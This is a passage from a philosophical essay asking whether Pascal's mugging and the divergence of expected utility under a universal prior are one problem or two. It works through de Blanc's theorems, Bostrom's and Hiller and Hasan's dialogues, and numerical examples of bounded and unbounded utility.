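A reader objected that the funnel should slope upwards, since acts with good likely effects probably have good unlikely effects too. The reader also said that most strange outcomes would be neither very good nor very bad. Kokotajlo accepted that the funnel need not be symmetric and that most outcomes lie near the middle. But he replied that every so often a new outcome makes everything before it negligible by comparison, and may reverse the sign of the total.

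The usual defence is that remote possibilities cancel out. A reader of Yudkowsky's original post observed that typing "QWERTYUIOP" could prevent immense suffering outside our simulation as easily as cause it. For everyday side effects, rough cancellation is enough. Kokotajlo points out that it hardly matters if helping someone across the street makes a hurricane more likely by one part in a trillion trillion.

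For payoffs as large as the mugger's, the cancellation has to be exact. In another of his examples, the mugger has a 1 in 10^10^10 chance of saving 10^10^10^10 lives, and the charity's chance of saving as many is 1 in (10^10^10 + 1). These probabilities differ by about 1 in 10^(2 × 10^10). Multiplying the number of lives by this difference removes only about 20 billion of its 10^10^10 digits, so paying the mugger still saves vastly more lives in expectation. Yudkowsky saw no reason why hypotheses on this scale should cancel exactly, and keep doing so as new evidence changes their probabilities.

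### The difference between paying and refusing

If the prior already contains hypotheses like these, the theory may not recommend paying after all. De Blanc's theorem seems at first to leave room for a recommendation. The environments in the 2007 proof return the same result for every untested input, so each one adds the same amount to the expected utility of paying and of refusing. These amounts cancel when we compare the two acts term by term, so the mugger's offer might then determine which act the theory recommends.

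A small change to the programs removes this hope. Under the standard prior, based on 2^-length, it is enough to take the programs that search for a universe with utility above n^2 and add an instruction to deliver that universe only if the agent pays, and an ordinary universe otherwise. The instruction takes a fixed number of bits, so each program's term in the difference still grows in proportion to n. Swapping "pay" and "refuse" in the instruction gives another family of programs, whose terms grow in the same way but favour refusing.

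De Blanc's construction extends this to much steeper priors. Suppose that some computable function V has no upper limit and is never greater than the utility function U. (The 2007 theorem allows huge losses in place of huge gains, which would leave the signs of the terms uncertain. De Blanc's 2009 paper uses a condition that fixes them.) Choose an ordinary result and measure all utilities from it, so that its own utility is zero. For each program n, define two hypotheses:

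- P_n rewards only paying. It returns the known results on tested inputs. If the agent pays, it runs program n and returns the first result y for which V(y) is at least as large as the program's output. On all other inputs it returns the ordinary result.
- R_n rewards only refusing. It is the same as P_n, except that "pay" and "refuse" change places.

If program n outputs 40, paying is better than refusing by at least 40 under P_n and worse by at least 40 under R_n. Whenever program n halts, the hypotheses P_n and R_n are both computable functions that fit the data, so the agent must give each a positive probability.

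The rest of the original proof carries over. B(j) is again the largest output of programs 0 to j, now run on one fixed input. The hypotheses built from those programs that halt have probabilities of at least 1/q(j), where the computable function q now covers both kinds. B(j) is again greater than q(j) for infinitely many j. The expected utility of paying minus that of refusing is the sum, over all hypotheses f, of

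probability of f × [U(f(pay)) − U(f(refuse))].

For each of those values of j, the program that outputs B(j) gives one term of at least 1, from its P hypothesis, and one term of at most −1, from its R hypothesis. B grows without limit, so there are infinitely many terms of each kind.

Such a sum has no finite total in any order. Adding enough positive terms before each negative one makes the running total climb to +∞, so paying looks infinitely better. Adding enough negative terms before each positive one makes the running total fall to −∞, so refusing looks infinitely better.

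Matching each P hypothesis with its R counterpart does not solve the problem. Suppose the terms for paying are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the terms for refusing are −1, −2, −3 and so on. Matching 1 with −1, 2 with −2 and so on gives a total of zero. But leaving the 1 unmatched and matching 2 with −1, 3 with −2 and so on gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Expected utility theory offers no reason to prefer one matching to the other.

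The mugger's speech can't settle the matter either. It is one more observation, and some hypotheses of each kind predict it word for word, so hearing it cannot make those hypotheses less probable. In some of them, the mugger is lying and something else rewards the agent for keeping its money.

Kokotajlo describes similar hypotheses in terms of genies. For any act A and any program X, there might be a genie who loves A and gives the universe a utility equal to the output of X. Kokotajlo expected an agent with unbounded utility to become obsessed with pleasing hypothetical genies, and to choose the acts that genies were more likely to love. With a universal prior, the agent can't even compare paying with refusing, because the genies who love each act contribute an infinite total, and the difference between the two totals is undefined.

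So paying never comes out as the best choice for an agent with a universal prior and an unbounded computable utility function. It seems best only when someone calculates the expected utility of the mugger's offer and ignores the other hypotheses. On this view, the mugging is the divergence problem with only a few terms of the sum added up. The argument does not cover Bostrom's Pascal, who has no universal prior and weighs only a few outcomes.

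### Agents with a finite list of hypotheses

An obvious reply is that no actual agent adds up infinitely many terms. In *Pascal’s Mugging*, Yudkowsky worries about an AI that uses "some bounded analogue of Solomonoff induction". If such an AI has limited computing power and can consider only finitely many hypotheses, its expected utility sum is always defined. The AI will then pay the mugger if the offer adds a large enough term to the sum, even though the sum doesn't diverge.

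But the verdict can depend on where the AI stops. Suppose the terms in the difference between paying and refusing are 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, doubling in size and alternating in sign.

| Hypotheses considered | Latest term | Running total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Pay |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | Refuse |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | Pay |
| 4 | −8 | −5 | Refuse |
| 5 | 16 | 11 | Pay |
| 6 | −32 | −21 | Refuse |

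Each term in the expected utility sum is larger than all the earlier terms combined, so the last hypothesis considered always determines the answer. More computing power therefore does not make the answer more reliable, since an AI that refuses to pay the mugger after considering 1,000 hypotheses will pay after considering one more.

A reader in the thread under *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* ran into a similar difficulty without any formal series. If the first mugger might be telling the truth, someone else might later threaten endless harm, so it seems best to save the $5 for that person. But the first mugger's punishment might leave the victim unable to deal with the later threat, so it seems best to pay now. The reader decided that this line of thought was unproductive. The harm in this example is infinite, but the reasoning reverses in the same way when each new threat is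 finite and much larger than the last.

Ignoring every outcome below some tiny probability doesn't help much. According to Kokotajlo, the expected utility is then well defined but depends mostly on outcomes just above the cut-off. A finite calculation is normally useful because it gets closer to the full answer as it includes more possibilities. When expected utility diverges, there is no full answer, so no finite set of possibilities counts as reasonably complete.

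However, the verdict does not have to flip. The same terms in the order 1, 4, −2, 16, −8, 64, −32 and so on give running totals of 1, 5, 3, 19, 11, 75 and 43. These stay positive, so the AI pays wherever it stops adding. The construction with P_n and R_n guarantees infinitely many large terms on each side, but not that they alternate in any particular list.

An AI might therefore reach a stable verdict only because rewards for paying happen to have slightly shorter descriptions in its programming language than rewards for refusing. More computing power would not change its advice, but the advice would depend on an arbitrary feature of the language. This is a good reason to distrust a finite agent's verdict, but the agent still has one. An AI that stops after the third hypothesis in the table will hand over the money.

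## The case that they are two problems

A mugging does not need an infinite sum. For Bostrom's Pascal, paying has only two possible outcomes, because the mugger either keeps the promise or doesn't. If the promised reward is worth V, the chance of receiving it is p, and the wallet is worth c, the expected gain from paying is

p × V − c.

The expected gain from paying the mugger is a definite number for any finite values, and it doesn't depend on the order in which we count the outcomes. With Pascal's figures, it is 99 happy days. People who object to the mugging think expected utility theory gives the wrong answer, whereas the theory gives no answer when expected utility diverges.

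### A gamble with two outcomes

Nothing in the calculation changes as the odds get longer. Suppose each of these gambles costs one happy day:

| Chance of winning | Prize in happy days | Expected value in days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 200 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 100 |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1,000 quadrillion | 100 |

An agent that values each day equally should find all four gambles equally attractive. Most people would gladly accept the gamble with a 1 in 2 chance, but hardly anyone would accept the mugger's offer, with its 1 in 10 quadrillion chance. The arithmetic is equally sound in every row, so anyone who refuses the mugger on principle has to reject the way expected utility theory weighs small probabilities.

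One common defence of expected value is that it works out in the long run. Branwen (2009), in *Notes on Pascal's mugging*, appeals to the law of large numbers, which implies that average winnings approach the expected value after enough trials. Pascal cannot live long enough for this to help him. If he pays a mugger every night for eighty years, he loses about 29,000 wallets and has about 3 chances in a trillion of ever being rewarded. He would need about 27 trillion years of muggings to expect a single success. Even so, his average winnings would eventually approach a finite value, whereas in the St. Petersburg game average winnings keep growing as the number of games increases.

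The mugger's story doesn't have to involve magic either. In Balfour's *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint. The argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and on the tiny but realistic chance that everyday actions affect it. Someone could be moved by this argument without having a universal prior or considering infinitely many hypotheses.

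The EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, has an entry that treats Pascal's mugging as separate from all the known paradoxes of infinity, on the grounds that it involves no infinite utilities or probabilities. That reason separates the mugging from Pascal's wager, in which the reward is infinite, but not from divergence. The St. Petersburg game and de Blanc's proofs involve infinitely many outcomes, but every prize in the game is finite, and so is the utility of every outcome in the proofs.

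The entry's conclusion therefore also requires that a mugging can have finitely many outcomes. Bostrom's dialogue meets this requirement, since his mugger names one finite reward and Pascal considers nothing else. But the two problems are separate only for the gamble the mugger describes. For an agent with a universal prior and an unbounded computable utility function, other hypotheses make the expected utility sum diverge whatever the mugger offers.

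People can also respond to the two problems differently. In the mugging, they can accept the theory's answer and pay. The EA Forum entry suggests that this becomes more plausible if people's brains can't adequately represent very large or very small numbers, because the feeling that paying is absurd would then be unreliable. *Why I'm a fanatic* accepts this kind of conclusion, defending the view that a tiny chance of a large enough finite payoff can be better than any sure good. But it attributes the strange results of the St. Petersburg paradox and divergent series to the mathematics of infinity, which causes trouble for many other views too.

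When the difference in expected utility between paying and refusing is undefined, the theory provides no answer to accept, so even someone willing to pay every mugger still needs to know what to do. This is a good reason to distinguish the two problems, although a wrong answer and a missing answer could still have a common cause.

### One mugger and 2^x muggers

Hiller and Hasan distinguish the mugging from the St. Petersburg paradox in another way, arguing that the mugging is the deeper problem. Yet in their dialogue, the mugger wins the argument by turning the offer into something very like a St. Petersburg game.

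The dialogue begins with the question from Bostrom's story of how likely the mugger is to keep any promise at all. Pascal objects that the mugger might promise a round square chocolate cake. After the mugger rules out impossible promises, Pascal says the chance is at most 1 in 10 quadrillion, but he won't give a positive minimum. The mugger presses for one because the offer is possible and involves only finite rewards. Pascal then asks for the largest reward the mugger could deliver. The mugger claims he can deliver any finite amount, so there is no largest reward, and Pascal still refuses.

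He offers his formula instead, 1/(10^6 × (x + 1,000)) for a promise of x days. To value an offer he hasn't heard yet, he also needs to know how likely the mugger is to promise each number of days. He guesses 1/2 for one day, 1/4 for two days, 1/8 for three days, and so on. The expected number of days is then the sum, over x = 1, 2, 3 and so on, of

x / (2^x × 10^6 × (x + 1,000)).

Hiller and Hasan give the total as about 1 × 10^-9 days of happiness, but it is about 2 × 10^-9, because the average promise is two days and the chance of delivery for promises this small is about one in a billion. Either total is far less than the day of happiness the wallet is worth.

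Pascal's guess about the promises hardly matters, because under his formula no promise is worth as much as a millionth of a day.

The mugger then introduces a Boss with much greater powers. Whenever the mugger promises x days, 2^x others will silently promise Pascal x days each. The mugger says that each of them is presumably at least as likely to deliver as the mugger is. Multiplying each term by 2^x cancels the 2^x underneath, which leaves the sum of

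x / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)).

These terms rise towards a millionth instead of shrinking towards zero, so the total grows without limit. It passes one day, the value of the wallet, after about a million terms. Pascal puts the chance that the story about the others is true at about 1 in 1,000 quadrillion. If the sum is multiplied by that chance, it still passes one day, but only after about 10^24 terms.

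The trick splits an enormous reward into many small promises, which Pascal judges separately. When x is 100, 2^100 muggers promise 100 days each, or about 10^32 days in total. Pascal's formula would give a single promise of that size a chance of about 1 in 10^38. But it gives each small promise a chance of about 1 in a billion, and Pascal doesn't lower that chance to account for the number of promises. If he applied the formula to the total reward, the expected value would stay below a millionth of a day. So a probability that falls in proportion to the reward leads to a divergent sum only because Pascal accepts the mugger's assumption about the other muggers.

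Pascal notices the resemblance to a coin game he played in St. Petersburg, where he paid a million rubles and got back four. He replaces his formula with 1/(10^6 × (2^x + 1,000)), which falls fast enough to offset the growing number of muggers and make the total finite again. If the Boss's story has a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being true, the total is about 5 × 10^-24 days, although Hiller and Hasan give 1 × 10^-25. The mugger complains that this change is ad hoc, since Pascal's only reason for it is that he doesn't want to pay. The Boss could also announce further powers, and Pascal would have to change the formula again.

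Pascal sums up his position as a choice between four unattractive options:

- He can give a minimum probability for any promise. The mugger will then name a large enough reward, and he should pay.
- He can give a formula that falls as fast as the reward grows. The Boss will turn the offer into a kind of St. Petersburg game, and he should pay.
- He can give a formula that falls exponentially faster and change it whenever the mugger or the Boss adds something, which is ad hoc.
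- He can refuse to give any formula. He has no independent reason to refuse, and if he can't give probabilities here, he may wonder whether he can give them for anything.

Only the formula that falls as fast as the reward leads to a divergent sum. A minimum probability is enough for the mugging in Bostrom's dialogue, where the calculation is finite. (Hiller and Hasan's own solution is to weigh the offer against equally likely rewards for refusing it.)

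Their reasons for calling the mugging deeper are mostly practical. A casino that offers the St. Petersburg game has to provide a coin and convince the player that it can pay. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the paradox because anyone offering the game is pretending to have an unlimited bank. The mugger needs no coin or bank, since Pascal's probability already includes the chance that the offer is a lie. The mugger can also offer happy days, whereas extra money is worth less and less to someone with a limited lifespan. Finally, the mugger can make the offer anywhere. He could tell Pascal to wire 1,000 livres at any time in return for a fantastic number of days, or readers could imagine that the next person they meet is secretly the mugger.

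These are good reasons to take a mugger more seriously than a casino, but they don't make the mugging a deeper problem than divergence under a universal prior. An agent with such a prior and an unbounded computable utility function faces divergence even without a casino, because it already gives some probability to being in a St. Petersburg game with prizes in units of utility. Divergence is therefore as hard to avoid as the mugger's offer.

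A more important difference in the dialogue is that Pascal has to supply his own probabilities for the mugger and can revise them, whereas a fair coin fixes the probabilities in the St. Petersburg game. This arguably makes the mugging easier to escape. It also raises the question of how much confidence a stranger's claim deserves, which doesn't come up in the coin game.

The Boss's intervention weakens Hiller and Hasan's claim that the mugging is deeper. Once Pascal's sum diverges, he is facing a St. Petersburg game with muggers in place of the coin, so this part of the dialogue can't show that the mugging is the deeper problem. But it supports a distinction between a finite mugging and a divergent sum. A single finite promise never has an infinite expected value. An infinite expected value requires infinitely many possible promises and the assumption that adding more muggers doesn't make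 each one less credible.

### Judging claims and valuing payoffs

Branwen finds two problems within the mugging itself. One is how to assign a probability to an arbitrary statement, and the other is how to value an act with a small chance of a very large payoff.

The problem of arbitrary statements arises when Bostrom's Pascal agrees to give odds on any promise the mugger might make. In *Counting on numbers*, Baumann (2009) notes that the mugger doesn't object when Pascal finds larger promises less credible. According to Branwen, Baumann considers it extremely implausible that the odds could be independent of the offer, but doesn't explain why.

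In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Branwen tries to supply the explanation. A mugger who may say anything could claim that a certain program halts, or make a claim about a digit of a number that no program can compute. Branwen doubts that anyone can give a probability that covers all such statements. Even if the mugger can promise only whole numbers of days, there are infinitely many possible offers. Branwen argues that they cannot all have a minimum probability above zero, because the probabilities would add up to infinity.

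This argument mixes up two kinds of probability. The mugger will make only one promise tonight, so the probabilities of the different promises he might make can't add up to more than 1, but the probabilities that he would keep each promise if he made it can. An honest magician, for example, would keep a promise of 10 days, 11 days or a million days. If Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger is such a magician, he can consistently give every promise at least that chance of being kept before he hears which one the mugger makes.

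Hearing the promise may still make Pascal more doubtful, as the mugger in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue admits. In Bostrom's version, Pascal would break even on 1,000 quadrillion days if his probability that the mugger will deliver were 1 in 10^18. He starts at 1 in 10^16, so the deal is good for him unless the size of the promise lowers his probability by a factor of more than 100.

Branwen also argues that no one can compute the odds in advance. The mugger might be a robot running any possible program, so the chance that it keeps a promise resembles Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. No program can compute that number exactly. But waiting for the details of the offer doesn't solve this, because no general method can predict whether a particular program will halt either. Solomonoff's prior is also uncomputable, so an agent that uses it has to approximate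 it whether or not it has heard the offer.

The problem of valuing payoffs remains even when there is nothing to judge. Suppose a lottery has exactly a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of paying 1,000 quadrillion happy days, and a ticket costs one day. Nobody has to decide whether a stranger is honest, but the expected gain is still 99 days. Branwen's distinction therefore cuts across the one between muggings and divergence:

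| | Known odds | Odds that depend on judging a claim |
|---|---|---|
| One huge finite payoff | The lottery ticket | Bostrom's mugger |
| Infinitely many payoffs without limit | The St. Petersburg game | An agent with a universal prior and unbounded computable utility |

Expected utility diverges in the St. Petersburg game even though a fair coin fixes every probability. The lottery ticket seems a bad buy even though its odds are known for certain. So the difficulty of judging strange claims can't fully explain either problem. Branwen is right that the mugging raises two questions, but one of them, how to value improbable payoffs, also arises when expected utility diverges. Branwen's distinction therefore gives only limited support to the view that the mugging and divergence are separate problems.

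### The offer as evidence

In de Blanc's 2007 theorem, the agent's only evidence is a finite set of test results, and there is no speaker. Someone facing a real mugger also has to judge that person, and the offer is evidence about the mugger.

It is unclear whether the mugger's offer is evidence for or against his claim to have magical powers. The mugger in Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* argues that a person's word must count at least slightly in favour of what they claim. Hiller and Hasan think it counts against the claim in this case. By Bayes' theorem, the offer makes magical powers less likely if someone who had them would be less likely to make the offer than someone who didn't. A being who could give Pascal quadrillions of happy days would probably not ask for his wallet.

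Suppose Pascal begins with a probability of 1 in 10^16 that the mugger has the powers and will use them as promised. He then decides that such a being is 1,000 times less likely than an ordinary person to try to mug him. His probability falls to about 1 in 10^19, and the promise of 10^18 days is worth only a tenth of a day. He should keep his wallet. But if the mugger raises the offer to 10^21 days, it is worth 100 days again. A fixed amount of evidence against the mugger increases how much he must promise, but a large enough promise still outweighs it.

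The offer may also give Pascal a reason to think that paying would bring the reward, even while it makes the mugger's powers less likely. Before the mugger speaks, Pascal has no particular reason to think that giving away his wallet will bring him happiness. Afterwards, if he supposes that the mugger really is a magician, it is natural to think that paying will help. His decision depends on how much more likely the reward is if he pays than if he refuses, and evidence against magical powers doesn't reduce this difference to zero.

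Readers of Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* disagreed about how much the mugger's words could matter. One argued that a mugger who really could harm vast numbers of people would do better to exaggerate and ask for more money. Once a number is too large to check or imagine, the reader said, it becomes irrelevant. Another replied that even a 1 in √(3^^^3) chance that the mugger is telling the truth is more than enough to justify paying, because the expected loss from 3^^^3 deaths would still be √(3^^^3) lives, a number far too large to write out. On this view, any evidence that favors paying even slightly is sufficient if the number of lives is large enough.

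A mugger could also provide much stronger evidence than a promise. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), a stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives for $5, then snaps their fingers and makes a giant silhouette appear. Someone who had given the claim a probability below 1 in a googolplex would apparently have to keep dismissing it. To change their mind, the display would need to be more than a googolplex times likelier if the claim were true than if it were false, and no display could be that convincing when the victim might be hallucinating. Someone who assigns a probability small enough to make the offer worthless may therefore be unable to respond sensibly to anything the mugger does next.

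Evidence about the mugger can reverse the decision in an ordinary mugging with a fixed offer, but it can't make a divergent expected-utility sum converge. De Blanc's 2009 divergence theorem holds after any finite history of observations, including one that contains the mugger's words and a silhouette in the sky.

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) considers a victim who is bad at assessing such evidence. In this sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him about a gang that preys on people with unbounded utility functions. Pascal and Arnauld imagine that, given how the muggers look, half have a 1 in 10^16 chance of being honest and the other half have a 1 in 10^20 chance. Pascal can't tell the two groups apart, so his estimates are no better than guesses. Whatever he guesses, the average chance of honesty is about 5 × 10^-17.

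Each mugger asks Pascal to estimate the chance that the mugger is honest, then offers a reward that Pascal will value at one and a half times the price of his wallet. If Pascal guesses 1 in 10^16, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10^16 days. Given the average chance of honesty, this is worth about 0.75 days, so Pascal should plan to refuse. If he guesses 1 in 10^20, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10^20 days, which is worth about 7,500 days. Pascal should therefore plan to refuse the muggers who seem more honest and pay the ones who seem less honest, because a lower estimate leads the mugger to promise much more, and the estimate may well be too low.

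Arnauld separates a theoretical problem from a practical one. The theoretical problem is that expected utility theory recommends sacrifices for a tiny chance of a large enough benefit, even after allowing for mistakes. The practical problem is how to correct estimates of very small probabilities. It can arise without a mugger, for example when donors choose between a well-understood way of preventing disease and a speculative project that might help far more people.

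Better estimates could improve both Pascal's decisions and the donors', but they would not make a divergent sum converge. De Blanc's theorem doesn't depend on any mistake in the agent's probabilities, so an agent that calculated every probability perfectly would still have no finite expected utility to compare.

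## Whether either problem can occur without the other

Simple examples show that an agent can have Pascal's mugging alone, the divergence of expected utility alone, or neither. If the two were the same problem, no agent could have one without the other. Most of these examples fail, however, if the agent has a universal prior. In all of them, the stranger asks for 5 utils (units of utility).

### The two conditions

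Suppose a stranger asks for c utils and promises V utils in return. Let p be the probability that the stranger delivers, given that the stranger has made this offer and the agent pays. The agent is open to mugging if, for some offer,

p × V > c.

This condition compares the promise with the price and leaves out any other effects of paying. Ordinary good bargains satisfy it too, so it describes a mugging only when p is very small.

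An agent may be open to being mugged for 5 utils but not for a trillion. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a LessWrong post from October 2010, defines vulnerability more strictly. Under this definition, an agent is vulnerable if a mugger can raise the value of an offer above any given amount just by changing a number in it, which means the agent can be mugged for any amount.

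Expected utility diverges if the sum, over all hypotheses h, of

probability of h × |utility of h|

has no finite total. The bars turn losses into positive numbers. Without them, a sum can seem to have a total that in fact depends on the order of its terms. *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility*, a post that LessWrong readers were discussing in June 2011, gives an example in which outcome n has probability 2^-n and utility (−2)^n/n. The terms are −1, 1/2, −1/3, 1/4 and so on, and in this order they add up to about −0.69. Taking one negative term, then four positive ones, then the next negative one, and so on, gives a total of 0. With the bars, the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which have no finite total, so this counts as divergence. If the total is finite with the bars, the order never matters.

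### Before and after the offer

The two conditions use different probabilities. Openness to mugging depends on how likely the stranger is to deliver after making a particular offer. Divergence depends on how likely it is, before the stranger speaks, that the stranger will make the offer and also keep it. For an agent that pays, this is

P(made and kept) = P(made) × P(kept, given that it was made).

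A stranger can therefore be so unlikely to make an offer that it adds almost nothing to the expected utility sum beforehand, even though the offer would be worth a lot to an agent that has heard it.

A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* illustrates the difference with a card trick. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10^30 chance that the mugger has magical powers and will keep any promise. If the mugger promises only an easy card trick, Pascal should put the chance of seeing one at about 0.8. The chance of a card trick done by real magic is still tiny, as someone replied, but people can do card tricks without magic. Quadrillions of extra happy days probably do require magic, so the chance of getting them may be hardly more than 1 in 10^30.

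The same commenter thought that an astronomically large promise should lower the probability enough to cancel its size. Another reader asked for a proof of this, because a simple program could interfere with other programs and have enormous effects. The post argues, against Baumann, that the size of the promise need not matter much, because the mugger would use the same magic to provide any reward. So Pascal should reconsider his probability when he hears the offer, but that alone does not tell him how far to lower it.

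### How fast credibility falls

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* distinguishes cases where the probability of delivery falls more slowly than the promise grows, in proportion to it, or faster. The table shows what a promise of x utils is worth in an example of each.

| Promise (x) | Slower: probability 1/√x | In proportion: probability 1/x | Faster: probability 1,000/x^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
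| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | 1 | 0.000000001 |

Suppose a mugger demands 5 utils and promises x utils in return. If the agent's probability that the mugger will deliver is 1/√x, every promise above 25 utils has an expected value above 5, and the mugger can demand any amount by promising enough. If the probability is 1/x, every promise has an expected value of 1 util, so the agent always refuses. If it is 1,000/x^2, the agent pays for a promise of 100 utils but refuses anything above 200.

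One reader of the 2010 post imagined "Pascal's Reformed Mugger", who asks for nothing and offers any amount of utility the victim requests. If the victim assigns a probability of 1/√x to receiving x units of utility, there is no best request, because a larger one always has higher expected utility. If the probability is 1/x, all requests are equally good, and if it is 1,000/x^2, the victim should request a modest amount.

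Branwen prefers a probability that falls in proportion to the size of the promise, because if it falls faster, a mugger can exploit the agent by splitting up the offer. Suppose the mugger asks for 50,000 utils in return for a promise of a million, and the agent assigns a probability of 1,000/x^2 to a promise of x utils. The promise then has an expected value of a thousandth of a util, so the agent refuses. The mugger instead makes 10,000 separate promises of 100 utils, asking 5 utils for each. Each promise has an expected value of 10 utils, so the agent accepts them all and hands over the 50,000.

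Splitting the offer matters if the agent's probability depends only on the size of each reward, although Branwen says it makes no difference when the probability falls in proportion to the reward. If the agent assigns a probability of 1/x to a promise of x utils, a promise of 1,000 utils has an expected value of 1 util, and the agent will not pay 5 utils for it. If the mugger instead makes ten promises of 100 utils for half a util each, each promise is still worth 1 util, so the agent accepts all ten and pays 5 utils in total.

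Branwen's claim holds if the probability also depends on the price, for example if it is 0.9 × price/reward. Every offer is then worth nine-tenths of its price, however the mugger divides it. If the factor were 1.1, the agent would pay at first, but Branwen expects the agent to lower the factor each time a mugger fails to deliver, which would limit its losses. However, this rule has the odd consequence that the mugger becomes more believable by asking for more money.

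### Mugging without divergence

A bounded utility function guarantees a finite sum but doesn't necessarily protect an agent from muggers. Suppose that no outcome is worth more than 10^30 utils, and that the agent gives a probability of 10^-15 to a promise of 10^25 utils. The promise is worth

10^25 × 10^-15 = 10^10 utils,

which is two billion times the price. To be sure of refusing, the agent would have to give even the largest promises a probability below 5 × 10^-30. Branwen has a smaller example, in which the limit is 20 billion and the mugger asks for 20. The mugger then succeeds if the victim sees more than a 1 in a billion chance of getting the full 20 billion.

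This agent does not meet the stricter definition of vulnerability, because no offer can be worth more than 10^30 utils to it. An agent can be open to mugging at every price only if its utility function is unbounded. Such an agent's expected utility can still be finite if it thinks large offers are rare.

Suppose the stranger will make exactly one offer from a numbered list. The agent assigns probability 2^-n to receiving offer n. Offer n promises 4^n utils, and the agent assigns probability n/4^n to the stranger keeping that promise. Offer n is therefore worth n utils to the agent once it has heard the offer.

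| Offer | Chance that the stranger makes it | Promise, in utils | Chance of delivery once made | Worth once heard | Contribution to the sum beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 4 | 1 in 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1 in 64 | 4,096 | about 1 in 683 | 6 | 0.094 |
| 20 | about 1 in 1 million | about 1.1 trillion | about 1 in 55 billion | 20 | 0.00002 |

The contributions are 1/2, 2/4, 3/8, 4/16 and so on, which add up to 2. Yet the agent will give up 5 utils for any offer from number 6 onwards, and a mugger who wants 1,000 utils only has to make offer 1,001.

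The agent is consistent in paying the mugger who makes offer 20, because it would have decided to do so before the mugger spoke. Paying for every offer would lose 3 utils on average, since an offer is worth 2 utils on average and costs 5. The agent's best plan is to pay only from offer 6 onwards, which would gain a sixteenth of a util on average.

*Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility* proves a general result about agents like this. If the agent observes evidence Y, then

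sum after Y ≤ (sum before Y) / P(Y).

If the sum is finite, no finite amount of evidence can make it diverge, as long as the agent gave that evidence a positive probability. The evidence can raise the sum to at most its original value divided by that probability, but this limit is very loose when the evidence is surprising. The chance of hearing offer 20 was about 1 in a million, so hearing it could raise the sum from 2 to as much as 2 million. The sum actually rises to 20, which is enough for the mugging to succeed.

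The post concludes that if expected utility converges, then huge threats must be either very unlikely to be carried out or very unlikely to be made. Only the first protects the agent from a mugger. The rarity of huge threats doesn't help once someone has made one, and a mugger who understands the agent will make one.

A commenter on the 2010 post proposed an "Anti-Mugging Axiom" with a similar gap. It requires that, whatever an agent knows, there is some upper limit on an event's probability multiplied by its utility. The agent in the table satisfies this axiom, because after it hears offer n the limit is n. But another reader pointed out that a mugger can raise the limit by changing the number in the offer. The commenter considered setting one limit for all states of knowledge but saw a serious drawback, because an agent with unbounded utility could then never come to believe in a large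 enough benefit, even a real one. The other reader suggested requiring a common limit only for offers that differ in a single number, so that other kinds of evidence could still persuade the agent.

### Divergence without mugging

Now suppose an agent believes that it is already in a St. Petersburg game, which will give it 2^n utils with probability 2^-n for each positive integer n, whatever it does. Its expected utility is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which diverges. A stranger then promises the agent 2^n utils in exchange for 5 utils, and the agent assigns this promise a probability of 2^-n. Whatever n the stranger chooses, the promise is worth only 1 util, which is less than the 5 requested, so the agent is not open to mugging.

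Expected utility theory doesn't tell this agent to refuse, because paying and refusing both have infinite expected utility. But if the agent compares the two acts for each result of the game, paying is always 4 utils worse. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) provides a way to make this comparison with totals, using the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite numbers of many sizes. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals an infinite number called ω, and adding a finite amount to one term of a sum raises the total by exactly that amount. Refusing is therefore worth ω and paying is worth ω + 1 − 5 = ω − 4, so the agent should refuse.

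An agent with an unbounded utility function can also avoid both problems. Suppose the probability of getting 2^n utils is 4^-n, whether they come from the game or a stranger's promise. The game's expected utility is then 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, and no promise is worth more than half a util.

This safety requires the agent to assign a probability of exactly zero to being in a St. Petersburg game with prizes in utils, and no evidence could change that probability. One critic of *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility* complained that the post makes up probabilities to get a desired result.

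### The St. Petersburg mugging

An agent that would refuse each prize on its own might still pay for a chance at all of them. In the St. Petersburg mugging, which dates from June 2011, someone who might be a god asks for a dollar and promises to flip a coin until it lands heads, then improve the universe by at least 2^N units of utility, where N is the number of tails that came first. The chance of N tails followed by a head is 1/2^(N+1), so each value of N adds at least half a unit to the expected utility of the promise. The total is infinite, and it stays infinite when multiplied by any positive probability that the offer is real. The same argument applies to every further dollar the victim has.

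The mugger can succeed even with a game that has finitely many prizes, all of them finite. Suppose the game pays 2^n utils if the first head comes on flip n, and the agent gives a fixed probability p to the mugger paying whatever prize the coin selects. If the game stops after N flips, it is worth p × N utils. With a p of 10^-16, a limit of 60 quadrillion flips makes it worth 6 utils, which is more than the price.

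But the agent that already expects a St. Petersburg prize has no fixed p for this stranger. It gives an outright promise of 2^n utils a probability of only 2^-n. If it is just as doubtful when the coin selects the prize, then prize n adds

2^-n × 2^-n × 2^n = 2^-n

to the value of the game, and the whole game is worth 1 util. In general, the value of the game is then an average of the values of the single promises, weighted by the chance of each result. If no single promise is worth 5 utils, the game can't be worth 5 either.

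The overall chance that the stranger pays the prize is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. Because the stranger is much more likely to pay when the prize is small, multiplying this chance by the infinite value of the game does not show that the offer is worth an infinite amount.

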